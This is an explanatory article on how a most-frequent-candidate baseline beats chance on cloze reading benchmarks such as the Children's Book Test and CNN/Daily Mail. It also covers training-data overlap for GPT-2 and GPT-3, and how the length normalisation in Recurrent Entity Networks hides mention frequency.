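# Frequency Baselines in Language Benchmarks with Candidate Answers, and How Normalisation Can Hide Them

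## What is a test with candidate answers, and what score counts as chance?

Many reading tests for language models consist of a passage, a question about it and a list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. They are easy to mark, because a program only has to compare the model's pick with the key, and researchers have used them since the mid-2010s to measure how well software understands text. On several of these tests, a rule that ignores the question and picks the answer mentioned most often in the passage does far better than random guessing. Normalisation, the rescaling of numbers inside a model or in its output, can erase the information about how often a word occurred. "Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks" (2016) describes a neural network that dropped a normalisation step on one such test, and explains that the step hid useful frequency information.

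Most of the tests discussed here use cloze questions, which ask the reader to fill in a word or name removed from a sentence. The possible answers form the candidate set, and the wrong ones are called distractors. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader picks the right candidate. It means little unless we know the chance accuracy, which is the score expected from guessing at random. With ten candidates, chance accuracy is 10%.

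### The Children's Book Test

The Recurrent Entity Network's designers made their change on the Children's Book Test (CBT). Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built this test at Facebook in *The Goldilocks Principle*, using 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of public-domain works. They cut the chapters into stretches of 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20 are the context, and the 21st is the query. They removed one word from the query and offered ten candidates for the missing word, all of which occur in the 21 sentences.

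The missing word belongs to one of four types, each with its own set of questions: named entities (such as people and places), common nouns, verbs and prepositions. Hill and colleagues drew the nine distractors at random from words in the context of the same type as the answer, so nobody picked them to be tempting. Five books supply the 10,000 test questions, and five others supply the 8,000 validation questions, which researchers use to tune a model. The remaining 98 books supply about 669,000 training questions.

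Hill and colleagues give an example from a story about a new schoolteacher, Esther. Mr. Baxter warns her to expect trouble from the boys, who are big, and says that Mr. Cropper, who opposed hiring her because he dislikes women teachers, will secretly back them up. Cropper then gives her a lift on her way home, and she is relieved to find him handsome and polite. The query reads "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and the candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther, course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite. (The passage has fewer than ten names, so common nouns fill up the list.) The answer is Baxter. To work this out from the passage, a reader has to see that the man who exaggerated must be the man who gave the warning.

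A reader can do much better than 10% on this item without looking at the story. The "Mr." before the gap rules out Esther and all the common nouns, leaving two candidates and a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The maximum-frequency baseline, which always answers with the most frequent candidate, gets this item wrong. It picks Cropper, which appears four times in the context, while Esther appears three times and Baxter once. But over all the named-entity questions, the baseline is right 33.5% of the time.

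To measure human performance, Hill and colleagues had 15 native English speakers answer a random tenth of the test questions. Some saw only the query, and others also saw the context.

| Missing word | People, query only | People, context and query |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.520 | 0.816 |
| Common noun | 0.644 | 0.816 |
| Verb | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Preposition | 0.676 | 0.708 |

Seeing the passage raised people's accuracy by almost 30 points when the missing word was a name and by about 3 points when it was a preposition. Even without the passage, people chose the right name about half the time, which is five times chance accuracy. The figures are a little rough because the 2,000 answers were spread over eight cells, about 250 in each, which leaves a margin of about five or six points either way.

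Several prepositions can fit a gap, but only the one in the book counts as correct. The recurrent neural networks of the time scored about 0.80 on prepositions, higher than people did. Hill and colleagues suspected that several candidates were often acceptable and that people tended to choose the less common one. *Embracing data abundance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2016) kept only the names and common nouns, as did most work on the CBT at that time, because those answers depend more on the context.

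### News articles, and lists of varying length

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind built a second test of this kind from articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Both outlets add bullet-point summaries to their articles. Replacing one name in a bullet point with a gap turns it into a cloze question about the article. About 300,000 articles gave roughly a million questions. Every entity named in the article is a candidate answer.

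Hermann and colleagues worried that a model might answer from general knowledge. A model trained on the Daily Mail will complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer" without reading the article. So they replaced each name with a marker such as ent193, using the same marker for every mention of the same person or thing, and shuffled the markers each time a question came up. In one of their examples, the query becomes "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer is ent193. Knowing who these people are no longer helps, but a program can still count how often ent193 occurs.

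Hill and colleagues kept the names in the CBT because they wanted to reward background knowledge as well as reading. When they tried placeholders as an experiment, their best network's score fell from 0.690 to 0.474 on verbs and from 0.666 to 0.581 on named entities, so most of its skill with names did not depend on the specific names.

With ten candidates on every question, chance accuracy on the CBT needs no calculation. The news articles have about 26 candidates on average and as many as 527 in a single case, and here one has to be more careful. A random pick from *n* candidates is right with probability 1/*n*. Chance accuracy for the whole test is the average of these probabilities over its *N* questions:

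chance accuracy = (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + … + 1/*n*_N) / *N*

Dividing one by the average list size gives a floor for chance accuracy, in this case 1/26, or 3.8%. The true figure is higher whenever the lists differ in length, because short lists raise chance accuracy by more than long lists lower it. For example, if a test has one question with 2 candidates and another with 50, the average list has 26 candidates, but chance accuracy is (0.5 + 0.02)/2 = 26%. List sizes in real articles are unlikely to vary that much, and the true figure is probably not far above 4%.

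A random guesser's score also varies by luck. On 2,500 questions with ten candidates each, about the size of the CBT test set for one word type, random guessing will score between roughly 8.8% and 11.2% 95% of the time. A score of 15% on such a set is therefore not luck. Something in the questions helps identify the answer, and it may or may not have to do with meaning.

### Vectors, match scores and softmax

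Neural networks answer these questions by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers called vectors. A network stores each word as a vector, which had 100 to 300 numbers in the memory networks that Hill and colleagues tested. Training adjusts these numbers until they are useful for the task. A vector can also represent something longer, such as the query or the few words around one mention of a candidate.

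A network measures how well two vectors match by taking their dot product: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. Suppose the query is (2, 1), a mention of Baxter is (3, 1) and a mention of Cropper is (1, 2). Baxter's score is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and Cropper's is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so Baxter is the better match. Real vectors have more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A vector's length is calculated like the diagonal of a rectangle, by squaring the numbers, adding them and taking the square root, so (3, 4) has length 5. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends on length as well as direction. If Cropper's vector doubles to (2, 4), its direction stays the same, but its score rises to 8 and beats Baxter's 7. Dividing every vector by its length removes this effect, because every vector then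 has length 1 and only direction affects the score. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). This is one form of model normalisation, a step inside a model that rescales vectors or weights.

Softmax, another normalisation, turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, but doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top weight to 0.87, so longer vectors tend to give more lopsided weights. Because the weights sum to one, a candidate can only gain weight that others lose.

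The memory networks in *The Goldilocks Principle* put these pieces together. They store parts of the context as vectors **c**₁, **c**₂ and so on, take the dot product of each with the query vector **q**, and pass the scores through softmax:

α_i = exp(**c**_i · **q**) / Σ_j exp(**c**_j · **q**)

The weights α_i are called attention. Bajgar and colleagues' network computes a weight in the same way for every word of the context.

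### Where the Children's Book Test stands now

The best memory network of 2015 scored 66.6% on named entities and 63.0% on common nouns. A year later Bajgar and colleagues trained networks on 14 million questions of the same design, more than 60 times as many as the CBT offers. A combination of several networks scored 78.4% on named entities and 83.7% on common nouns, where Hill's human readers scored 81.6%.

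Bajgar and colleagues doubted the human figure. They gave ten people from their laboratory, none of them a native English speaker, a hundred validation questions that their system had got wrong. These people solved 66% of the named-entity questions and 82% of the common-noun ones. Bajgar and colleagues calculated that a system that was right whenever either the machine or a person was right would score over 92% on named entities and over 96% on common nouns. For named entities in the test set, the calculation is 78.4 + 0.66 × 21.6 ≈ 92.7. These are generous estimates of human performance, because they assume that people would never miss a question the machine got right. The paper reporting the next well-known result nevertheless took its human level from this study instead of using Hill's lower figure, and it seems to have used these estimates.

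GPT-2, a language model from 2019, achieved that result. Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, so it is easy to test them with cloze questions. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues put each candidate into the gap in turn, computed the probability of that word together with the rest of the sentence, and chose the candidate with the highest probability. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on named entities. These scores are for the validation questions, because one of the five books in the CBT test set, *The Jungle Book*, was in GPT-2's training text. OpenAI described the model's tests as zero-shot, meaning that it wasn't trained on data specific to them.

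With GPT-3, the overlap became so large that the developers published no CBT score, although they had planned to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that almost the whole CBT was in the model's training data. The developers flagged a question, roughly, if it shared 13 words in a row with that data, and they could not extract a reliable clean remainder.

Overlap with the training data threatens the CBT more directly than it does many other tests, because a CBT query is itself a sentence from the book. A model that has memorised the book has therefore memorised the missing word. For three question-answering sets, by contrast, GPT-3's developers found the source passages in the training data but, in the cases they checked, not the questions with their answers. It is unknown how much overlap would have raised GPT-3's score on the CBT, and the effect may be small. On LAMBADA,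 which asks for the last word of a passage, the same developers found substantial genuine overlap, yet GPT-3's score on the clean questions was within half a percent of its score on the full set.

Newer scores come from small research models, for which the CBT is one quick check among several. *MoEUT* (2024), which describes a language model that reuses its layers, reports about 81% for models with 44 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 89% to 90% for models with a billion. *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2025) reports about 84% at 158 million parameters and about 90% at 679 million. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, but the comparison is loose because *MoEUT* averages over the CBT's tasks. If those tasks are the four word types, the average includes verbs and prepositions, which were already easy for networks in 2015. Hill's human readers average 79% over the four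 types, so even the smallest of these models would score slightly higher.

Training data affects the score. At 44 million parameters, the models in *MoEUT* trained on academic papers scored about 69%, twelve points below those trained on web pages. At 244 million, they were still about eight points behind. This may be because web text contains the books themselves, or just because it contains more storytelling, but we can't tell which from the scores.

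No developer of a leading model appears to have published a CBT score since GPT-2. Outsiders also can't easily check what such models were trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found enough published information to judge the overlap between training and test data for 9 of them. The CBT's books are free to download, and GPT-3's training data already contained nearly all of the test in 2020, so it is safer to assume that a large model was trained on the books.

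## Why is the most frequent candidate so often right?

Hill and colleagues tried two versions of the maximum-frequency baseline on the CBT, neither of which uses the query. The context version, which picked Cropper in the story about Esther, chooses the candidate that appears most often in the passage. The corpus version chooses the candidate that appears most often in the training books. Both versions break ties at random.

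| Missing word | Context, test | Context, validation | Corpus, test | Corpus, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.335 | 0.299 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Common noun | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.158 | 0.192 |
| Verb | 0.285 | 0.219 | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| Preposition | 0.275 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.346 |
| Chance | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Choosing the candidate that appears most often in the passage gives two to three times chance accuracy for every type of word. Some methods score lower even though they use the query. Hill and colleagues tried putting each candidate in the query's gap, sliding the query along the passage, and choosing the candidate that gave the best word overlap at any position. This got 16.8% of the names right, half as many as counting. Even one of their trained memory networks, which stored the passage as whole sentences, scored below counting on names, at 31.8%.

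### Why the best place to count depends on the type of word

Context frequency works better for names and common nouns, and corpus frequency works better for verbs and prepositions. The pattern is the same in the test and validation books, so it is probably not an accident of selection.

Each story has its own characters. The name "Esther" may appear hundreds of times in one book and never in the others, so counts from other books are little help in guessing a missing name. They help more with common nouns, because words like "time" and "man" are common everywhere, though a story about a school will use "teacher" far more than most books do.

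Prepositions have much the same frequencies in every book, and here the passage is simply too short to count in. Suppose that one preposition makes up 1% of all the words in children's books and another makes up 0.7%. A passage of 445 words, the average in the test set, will contain about 4.5 of the first and 3.1 of the second. These numbers vary so much from passage to passage that the rarer word comes out ahead roughly a quarter of the time. In the 5.5 million words of the training books, the counts would be around 55,000 and 38,500, which leaves no doubt about the order. The same goes for common verbs such as "said". (Language models also learn these general frequencies from their training text, which affects how they score candidates.)

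Another experiment by Hill and colleagues supports this account. They tested an n-gram model, which judges a word by the few words next to it using statistics from the training books, with and without a cache that mixes in the frequency of each word in the passage. The cache raised accuracy from 39.0% to 43.9% on names and from 54.4% to 57.7% on common nouns. It made almost no difference on verbs (77.8% without it, 77.2% with it) and lowered accuracy on prepositions from 76.8% to 67.9%. So the passage counts add information about names that the neighbouring words don't contain, but they mainly add noise for prepositions, where the neighbouring words are already enough to answer most questions.

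The corpus version scores 5.2% on names in the validation set, only half of chance accuracy. With 2,000 questions, bad luck can't explain this. A likely cause is the common nouns that fill up short lists, such as "course" and "right" in the story about Esther. These nouns are never the answer to a named-entity question, but they are far more common in the training books than most characters' names, so the corpus version will often choose one of them.

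The test and validation scores also differ partly because each set comes from only five books, so the questions are not independent. One book with an unusual style or a dominant hero can shift the score for the whole set. If the questions were independent, a difference of more than about three points between the two sets would be unusual, yet the context version differs by 6.6 points on verbs, and the corpus version by 7.2 points. The context version's score on names is therefore better treated as about 30% than as 33.5%.

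### How the questions favour frequent words

Hill and colleagues report these scores without explaining them. The explanation here is an inference from how they built the test. The missing word comes from running text, so a name that occurs often is more likely to be the one removed. The distractors also come from the passage, but each distinct word can enter the candidate set only once, however often it occurs. A main character and a passer-by can therefore each appear once in the set, even though the passage mentions the main character many more times.

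In an invented passage, ten names occur 9, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, 26 mentions in total, and all ten are candidates. If the next sentence uses each name with a probability proportional to its count, the most frequent name is the answer with probability 9/26, or 35%. The second most frequent has a probability of 5/26, or 19%, and each of the five rarest has a probability of 1/26, or 4%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

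In general, if candidate *i* occurs *n*_i times in the passage, then

P(*i* is the answer) = *n*_i / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*₁₀)

and the expected accuracy of the context version is the largest count divided by the sum. In other words, it is the share of mentions that belong to the most frequent candidate. If all ten names occurred equally often, the share would be 1/10 and counting would be no better than guessing. Ties make no difference to the expected score. If two names share first place with 3 mentions each out of 14, each is the answer with probability 3/14, and so is the winner of a coin toss between them.

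The example comes close to the measured 33.5%, but this proves nothing because the counts are made up. They are at least plausible for a story with a hero, a companion and several minor figures.

When a passage has more than ten names, some are left off the candidate list. The formula still holds for the ten on the list if every name except the answer is equally likely to be chosen as a distractor. The probability of producing a particular list then depends on which name is the answer only through that name's count.

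The way distractors are chosen affects how often the most frequent candidate is right. A hypothetical test might offer only two candidates from the same passage, one with 9 mentions and the other with 1. If the designers chose the distractor evenly from the other names, the frequent name is the answer 90% of the time. If they chose it by picking a random mention, the frequent name is the answer only about 60% of the time, because a name with 9 mentions is then also the most likely distractor. Hill and colleagues write only that they selected the distractors at random from words in the context, which fits either method. The method makes no difference when the passage has ten names or fewer, because all of them become candidates.

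Real passages don't fit the formula as neatly. The common nouns used to fill out short lists help the context version but hurt the corpus version. The story about Esther has only three names, with 4, 3 and 1 mentions. The formula gives Cropper a 4/8 chance of being the answer, even though the list has ten entries, because the seven common nouns cannot be right. Most of those nouns occur only about once in the passage, so a rule that counts mentions rarely picks them.

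The 21st sentence also continues the 20th, so a character who was just present is likely to come up again, while one who left the scene early in the passage may not, however often they were mentioned. This could make the rule more or less accurate. A character at the centre of attention also tends to appear as "he" or "she". In the query about Mr. Baxter, Esther is the "she" who does the thinking, so she is present in the sentence but her name can't be the missing word. Pronouns don't add to a name's count either, so the context version may underrate the main character.

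### Evidence from the news articles

Hermann and colleagues used the context version on their news questions, where it scored 33.2% on CNN and 25.5% on the Daily Mail. These scores are similar to those on the CBT but more impressive, because chance accuracy on the news questions is probably not far above 4%.

The table shows how often the answer in their validation data was among the *N* most frequent entities in the article. For comparison, the last column gives the values expected if an article has 26 entities, each entity's chance of being the answer is proportional to its count, and the counts follow Zipf's law, a rough regularity of language in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

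| Answer is among the top | CNN | Daily Mail | Zipf's law, 26 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 42.4% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 68.1% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 85.1% | 85.5% | 76.0% |

The real figures rise gradually, like the calculated ones, but somewhat faster. The most frequent entity is not a special case, since the second most frequent is the answer about 17% of the time on both sites, and the third about 10% or 11%. We would expect this if an entity's chance of being the answer rose with its number of mentions. It isn't proof, because the actual counts in the articles may not follow Zipf's law.

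Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, made a similar count for the test questions. They found that the answer was likely to be one of the more frequent candidates, and their plots for the CBT and the news look almost identical.

The explanation is slightly different for news, where the query comes from a summary rather than the article's next sentence. An editor's summary mentions the people the story is about, and the article names those people most often, so frequency is a sign of importance. Hermann and colleagues strengthened this signal a little by discarding every question whose answer did not occur in the article. Their markers also make the counts more accurate, because a program that matches exact strings would count "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" as different names.

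### Skipping the names in the query

Hermann and colleagues improved the rule by excluding every entity that already appears in the query, reasoning that a cloze question is unlikely to mention the missing entity a second time. This version, which they call exclusive frequency, raised the score from 33.2% to 39.3% on CNN and from 25.5% to 32.8% on the Daily Mail.

The gain comes from how they made the questions. They replaced one entity at a time, so a bullet point with two names can produce two questions. One bullet point is about the producer, Oisin Tymon, who will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson. If Clarkson is the most frequent name in the article and Tymon the second, the plain rule answers "Clarkson" both times. It is right when Clarkson's name is missing but wrong when Tymon's is, even though Clarkson's marker is then in the query. The exclusive rule excludes Clarkson in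 the second case and gets both questions right.

Trained networks can also fail to learn this rule fully. When Hill and colleagues removed candidates that appeared in the bullet point, the accuracy of their best single memory network rose from 66.8% to 68.4% on the CNN test questions. On the validation questions it changed by only 0.1 points, so the network may already have learned most of the rule.

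The exclusion does not help on every dataset. *Quasar* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017) introduced two sets of questions that come with a large collection of text instead of a single passage. A search engine retrieves documents that match the question, and a program then looks for the answer in them. One set, QUASAR-T, has trivia questions, such as which film 7-Eleven promoted by converting some of its stores into Kwik-E-Marts. The other, QUASAR-S, has cloze questions made from definitions of software terms on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

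A search for "7-Eleven" and "Kwik-E-Marts" returns text full of those words, so picking the most frequent candidate will give one of them unless words in the question are skipped. On trivia questions whose answer occurs in the retrieved text, skipping them raised accuracy from 18.7% to 28.6% when both versions read 20 long documents. With single sentences instead of long documents, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 34.2%, but that comparison is less clean because the plain version used 10 sentences and the version that skipped question words used 70.

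On the software questions, the same exclusion lowered accuracy from 23.1% to 19.7%, with 15 long documents for both versions. Dhingra and colleagues put the name of the defined term at the front of each question, and the missing word is sometimes that term, so excluding the words in the question excludes the right answer. For example, one question begins "java — java is a general-purpose object-oriented programming language", and the word missing later in the sentence is "java".

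### Other tests, and where counting fails

If frequent candidates are often right because the answer comes from text about the same people and things as the passage, then picking the most frequent candidate should also work on other tests built this way, and should do worse when the answer comes from somewhere else. Four more tests, one of which has a second set of questions, provide a way to check this.

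*Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used Chinese children's stories. For the cloze questions, a program removed a noun from a sentence in the story, and people then selected the suitable questions. For a second set, people read a story and wrote their own questions, such as "Who was shouting for help?" There is no list of candidates, so any word in the story may be the answer.

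*CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) makes cloze questions from medical case reports, which end with a few learning points that summarise the case. Each question is one of these points with a medical term removed, and the paper's rules choose an answer from the terms in the rest of the report.

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced two datasets, WikiHop and MedHop, whose questions came from databases of facts. One WikiHop question, for example, is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. A program started from the article on the gardens and followed links to other Wikipedia articles, and the countries it reached became the candidates. MedHop uses research abstracts, and its questions are about which drug interacts with a given drug.

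| Test | Where the answer comes from | Most frequent in the passage | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | Next sentence of the story | 33.5% | 10% |
| CNN | Summary of the article | 33.2% | about 4% |
| Daily Mail | Summary of the article | 25.5% | about 4% |
| Chinese stories, cloze | Sentence in the story | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Chinese stories, written questions | Question by a human reader | 8.7% | 1.5% |
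| CliCR | Summary of the case report | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| WikiHop | Database | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| MedHop | Database | 9.5% | 13.9% |

The rule beats a random pick by a wide margin on every test whose answers come from the text, its summary or a reader's question about it. It fails on both tests whose answers come from a database. (On the news test in *Who did What* (2016), it scored 61% before the designers filtered the questions.)

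The Chinese scores are low in absolute terms because there are so many possible answers. Cui and colleagues describe their rule as choosing the most frequent word in the document. Taken literally, this would usually return a comma or a grammatical particle, so they presumably excluded those. They also unintentionally helped the rule, because their cloze-question generator only blanked out words with a frequency above two. If that frequency was counted within the story, as it presumably was, a word that occurs once or twice could not be an answer.

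The two sets of Chinese questions are comparable because their stories are of the same kind and a random pick does about equally well on both. Picking the most frequent candidate gets 14.1% of the cloze questions right and 8.7% of the questions that people wrote. The frequency requirement doesn't apply to the second set. People writing questions also don't have to choose words in proportion to their counts, and may prefer a detail. But 8.7% is still about six times the random score, and these questions are often about the main characters too.

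The answer occurs word for word in the report for only 59% of the clinical questions, which limits what any rule of this kind can achieve. Šuster and Daelemans found that the other answers were missing mostly because of differences in wording, such as "bedwetting" in the report and "enuresis" in the learning point. They accept synonyms from a medical dictionary as correct, which recovers some of these cases. Different wordings probably also lower an answer's count, since a condition that goes by three names in one report has its mentions split among them. This is less of a problem for characters in a story and the markers in the news articles.

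On WikiHop, the most frequent candidate was no better than a random one. Each passage there combines opening paragraphs from linked articles, and no author chose the answer while writing about the combined text. How often a country appears depends on which articles the program found. An article about the Arabian Sea will mention Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India, whatever the question is. For MedHop, Welbl and colleagues went further and added documents so that every candidate had the same number of link paths leading to it.

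The exact figures for these two tests are somewhat uncertain. MedHop has only 546 test questions with about nine candidates each, so chance accuracy should be near 11%, and the random pick that scored 13.9% was probably lucky. On the part of WikiHop where human annotators had confirmed that the answer follows from several documents, choosing the most frequent candidate scored 15.9% and guessing scored 12.2%, so frequency may still weakly predict the answer in those questions.

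Welbl and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate that had most often been the correct answer to the same type of question in the training data. Unlike counting occurrences in text, this worked on these tests, scoring 38.8% on WikiHop and 58.4% on MedHop. The database makes some answers much more common than others. Aspirin interacts with 743 other drugs and isotretinoin with only 34, so aspirin is a good guess whenever it is on the list. When Welbl and colleagues replaced the candidates with random placeholders that changed from question to question, the scores fell to 12.0% and 10.4%, about the same as guessing.

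## How did a normalisation step hide frequency in the Recurrent Entity Network?

The Recurrent Entity Network, or EntNet, reads a story once, in order, and stores a separate vector for each person or thing it tracks. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for stories in which facts change, such as where people are and what they are carrying. After each sentence, the network divides every stored vector by its length, which makes old facts fade. This division can also erase how often the story mentioned someone, and the network did better on the CBT without the division.

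### Slots, keys and gates

The network has between 5 and 20 memory slots. Each slot *j* has a key **w**_j, which stays the same while the network reads, and a content vector **h**_j, which changes. The key marks what the slot is about, so a slot for Mary could have the word vector for "Mary" as its key, and its content would come to represent where she is and what she is holding.

The story arrives in pieces, usually sentences. The network turns each piece into a single vector **s** by multiplying the vector of each word, number by number, by a learned mask for its position, and adding up the results. It then carries out four steps for every slot:

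g_j = σ(**s** · **h**_j + **s** · **w**_j)

**h̃**_j = φ(U**h**_j + V**w**_j + W**s**)

**h**_j ← **h**_j + g_j **h̃**_j

**h**_j ← **h**_j / |**h**_j|

The gate g_j controls how much of the new information enters the slot. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For example, −3 becomes 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95. The gate opens when the new piece matches either the slot's key or its content. Henaff and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden". The gates for Mary's and the ball's slots both open for the first sentence because it matches their keys. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but by then the ball's slot contains information about Mary, so its gate can open through the content match and the slot can record that the ball has moved too.

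The vector **h̃**_j is the proposed change to the slot. The network computes it from the slot's content, the slot's key and the new piece, using three matrices (grids of learned numbers) U, V and W, shared by all slots. The function φ either leaves the result unchanged or rescales its negative numbers. The network then multiplies the change by the gate and adds it to the slot. Finally, in the normalisation step, it divides the slot by its length |**h**_j|.

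To answer a question, the network encodes it as a vector **q**, takes the dot product of **q** with each slot, and passes the ten or twenty results through softmax. On most tasks, another layer then uses these weights to combine the slots and pick a word from the vocabulary.

### Why the network divides each slot by its length

Henaff and colleagues included the division so that the network could forget. It gives every slot length 1, so only the slot's direction can carry information. Adding a vector that points elsewhere turns the slot away from its old direction, which weakens the old information.

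This argument needs a small correction, because the addition turns the slot whether or not a division follows. What the division does is shrink the old content to make room for the new. In one of the paper's sample stories, Mary travels to the hallway and later goes to the garden. Suppose that her key and the vectors for the two places are perpendicular and have length 1, that her slot starts out equal to her key, and that each sentence simply adds the place with a fully open gate. Without division, the slot ends up as key + hallway + garden, and a question about her location matches both places equally well. With division, "hallway" enters with a weight of 0.71, then falls to 0.5 when "garden" enters with 0.71. The most recent place wins, which is the right answer. (A trained network could also learn to subtract the old place, using the matrix U.)

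Henaff and colleagues tested EntNet on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short artificial stories of this kind. With 10,000 training examples per task, EntNet was the first model to reach an error of 5% or less on all 20. They also examined a version with one slot per entity after it had read the sample story. The word closest to Mary's slot was "garden", and the word closest to the football's was "hallway", where John had put it down.

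### One slot for each candidate

For the CBT, Henaff and colleagues gave the network ten slots, one for each candidate, with the candidate's word vector as the key. As in their other experiments, each slot's content initially matched its key. The input consisted only of five-word windows, each centred on one mention of a candidate, a format they took from Hill and colleagues' memory networks.

The story about Esther produces about 15 windows, four centred on Cropper and one on Baxter. One of Cropper's windows, "that Mr. Cropper would carry", closely resembles the query's window, "that Mr. ___ had exaggerated", although Cropper is the wrong answer. The evidence for Baxter is spread over many sentences and doesn't fit into any window.

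All ten slots receive every window, and the gates determine how much each slot takes in. Henaff and colleagues encoded the windows with one set of masks for the gate and another for the update. They don't give a reason, but a plausible one is that the gate has to detect which candidate is in the middle of the window, while the update should store the words around it.

The network needs no further layer to produce an answer. The softmax weight of each slot is the probability of its candidate.

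### How the simplified network adds up mentions

Henaff and colleagues got their best results from a simpler network. They set U and V to zero, made W the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged), and did the same with φ. The proposed change then reduces to the window itself:

**h̃**_j = 0 + 0 + **s** = **s**

They also removed the division. Each window now just adds to the slot, in proportion to the gate. After *T* windows, the slot contains

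**h**_j = **w**_j + g_j1 **s**_1 + g_j2 **s**_2 + … + g_jT **s**_T

and its match with the query is

**q** · **h**_j = **q** · **w**_j + Σ_t g_jt (**q** · **s**_t)

The term **q** · **w**_j compares the query with the candidate's own word vector and does not use the story. This kind of comparison is enough to answer some CBT questions. One of Hill and colleagues' simpler models scores candidates by comparing them with the words around the gap, and its best version got 40.2% of the names and 50.6% of the common nouns right.

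Frequency enters through the sum. If a candidate has *n* mentions, its gate is fully open for them, and their windows match the query by *m* on average, the sum gains *n* × *m*. More mentions therefore raise the score if *m* is positive and lower it if *m* is negative, which happens when the windows tend to point away from the query. The equations allow both cases, but training on questions where frequent candidates are often right will push the vectors towards positive matches.

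Gates that fail to close do little harm. A window unrelated to a slot has a dot product near 0 with both the slot's key and its content, so the gate is about 0.5 and half of the window is still added to the slot. But every unrelated slot receives the same half share. Suppose each gate is 0.95 for the candidate's own windows and 0.5 for all others. A candidate's score is then the key term, plus half of the total match of all the windows in the story, plus 0.45 times the total match of its own windows. The second term is the same for all ten candidates, so it doesn't affect the softmax weights. If the network divides each slot by its length, this term no longer cancels, because the slots have different lengths.

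The gate can also make frequent candidates stronger than their counts alone would. Each window that enters a slot makes the slot's content more similar to later windows of the same kind, which opens the gate further. If a slot starts empty and receives five identical windows of length 1, and its key is ignored, the gate is 0.50 for the first window, then 0.62, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.94. The slot ends up with 3.68 times the window, more than seven times the 0.50 that a single mention would leave. If the slot is divided by its length after every step, its dot product with such a window is at most 1, so the gate never rises above 0.73. Real windows are less alike, and the CBT network encodes them differently for the gate and for the update, so the effect depends on how similar the two encodings become in training.

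### What the division does to the count

A small example shows how the division can change the answer. Suppose the gates are fully open and we ignore the keys. Candidate A has five mentions with identical windows of length 1, each matching the query by 0.3. Candidate B has one mention, whose window also has length 1 and matches the query by 0.8.

| | A (five mentions) | B (one mention) |
|---|---|---|
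| Match of each window | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Length of the slot | 5 | 1 |
| Score without division | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Score with division | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Softmax weight without division | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Softmax weight with division | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Without division, A wins because it has five mentions. The length of A's slot stores that count, so dividing by the length removes it. A's five windows then count as one, and B wins because its single window is a better match.

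In the story about Esther, Cropper has four mentions and Baxter has one, so if the scores are added up, Baxter's only window would have to match the query more than four times as well as Cropper's average window for Baxter to win. The division would help on that question, but it probably hurts over the whole test, because the most frequent candidate is right far more often than chance.

### Recent windows count for more

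In the example, the windows are identical, so the network gets the same result whether it divides A's slot once at the end or after every window. When the windows differ, dividing after every window also favours the most recent ones.

Suppose a slot adds up five window vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. If the network divides the slot by its length once at the end, each window has a weight of 1/√5, or 0.45. If it divides after every window, each new window shrinks the weights of all earlier ones by a factor of √2, and the weights from first to last are 0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.71. Suppose only one of the five windows matches the query, by 0.8. The slot then scores 0.57 if that window came last but 0.20 if it came first. Without any division, it scores 0.8 in both cases.

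Windows about other candidates also shrink a slot's old content. If the gate is half open for a perpendicular window, normalisation divides the old content by √1.25. After ten such windows, about a third of it is left.

This suits tracking Mary's location, since only the latest place counts. For predicting a missing name in a novel, a preference for recent windows may help a little, because the query continues the scene, but the most informative mention could be anywhere in the passage.

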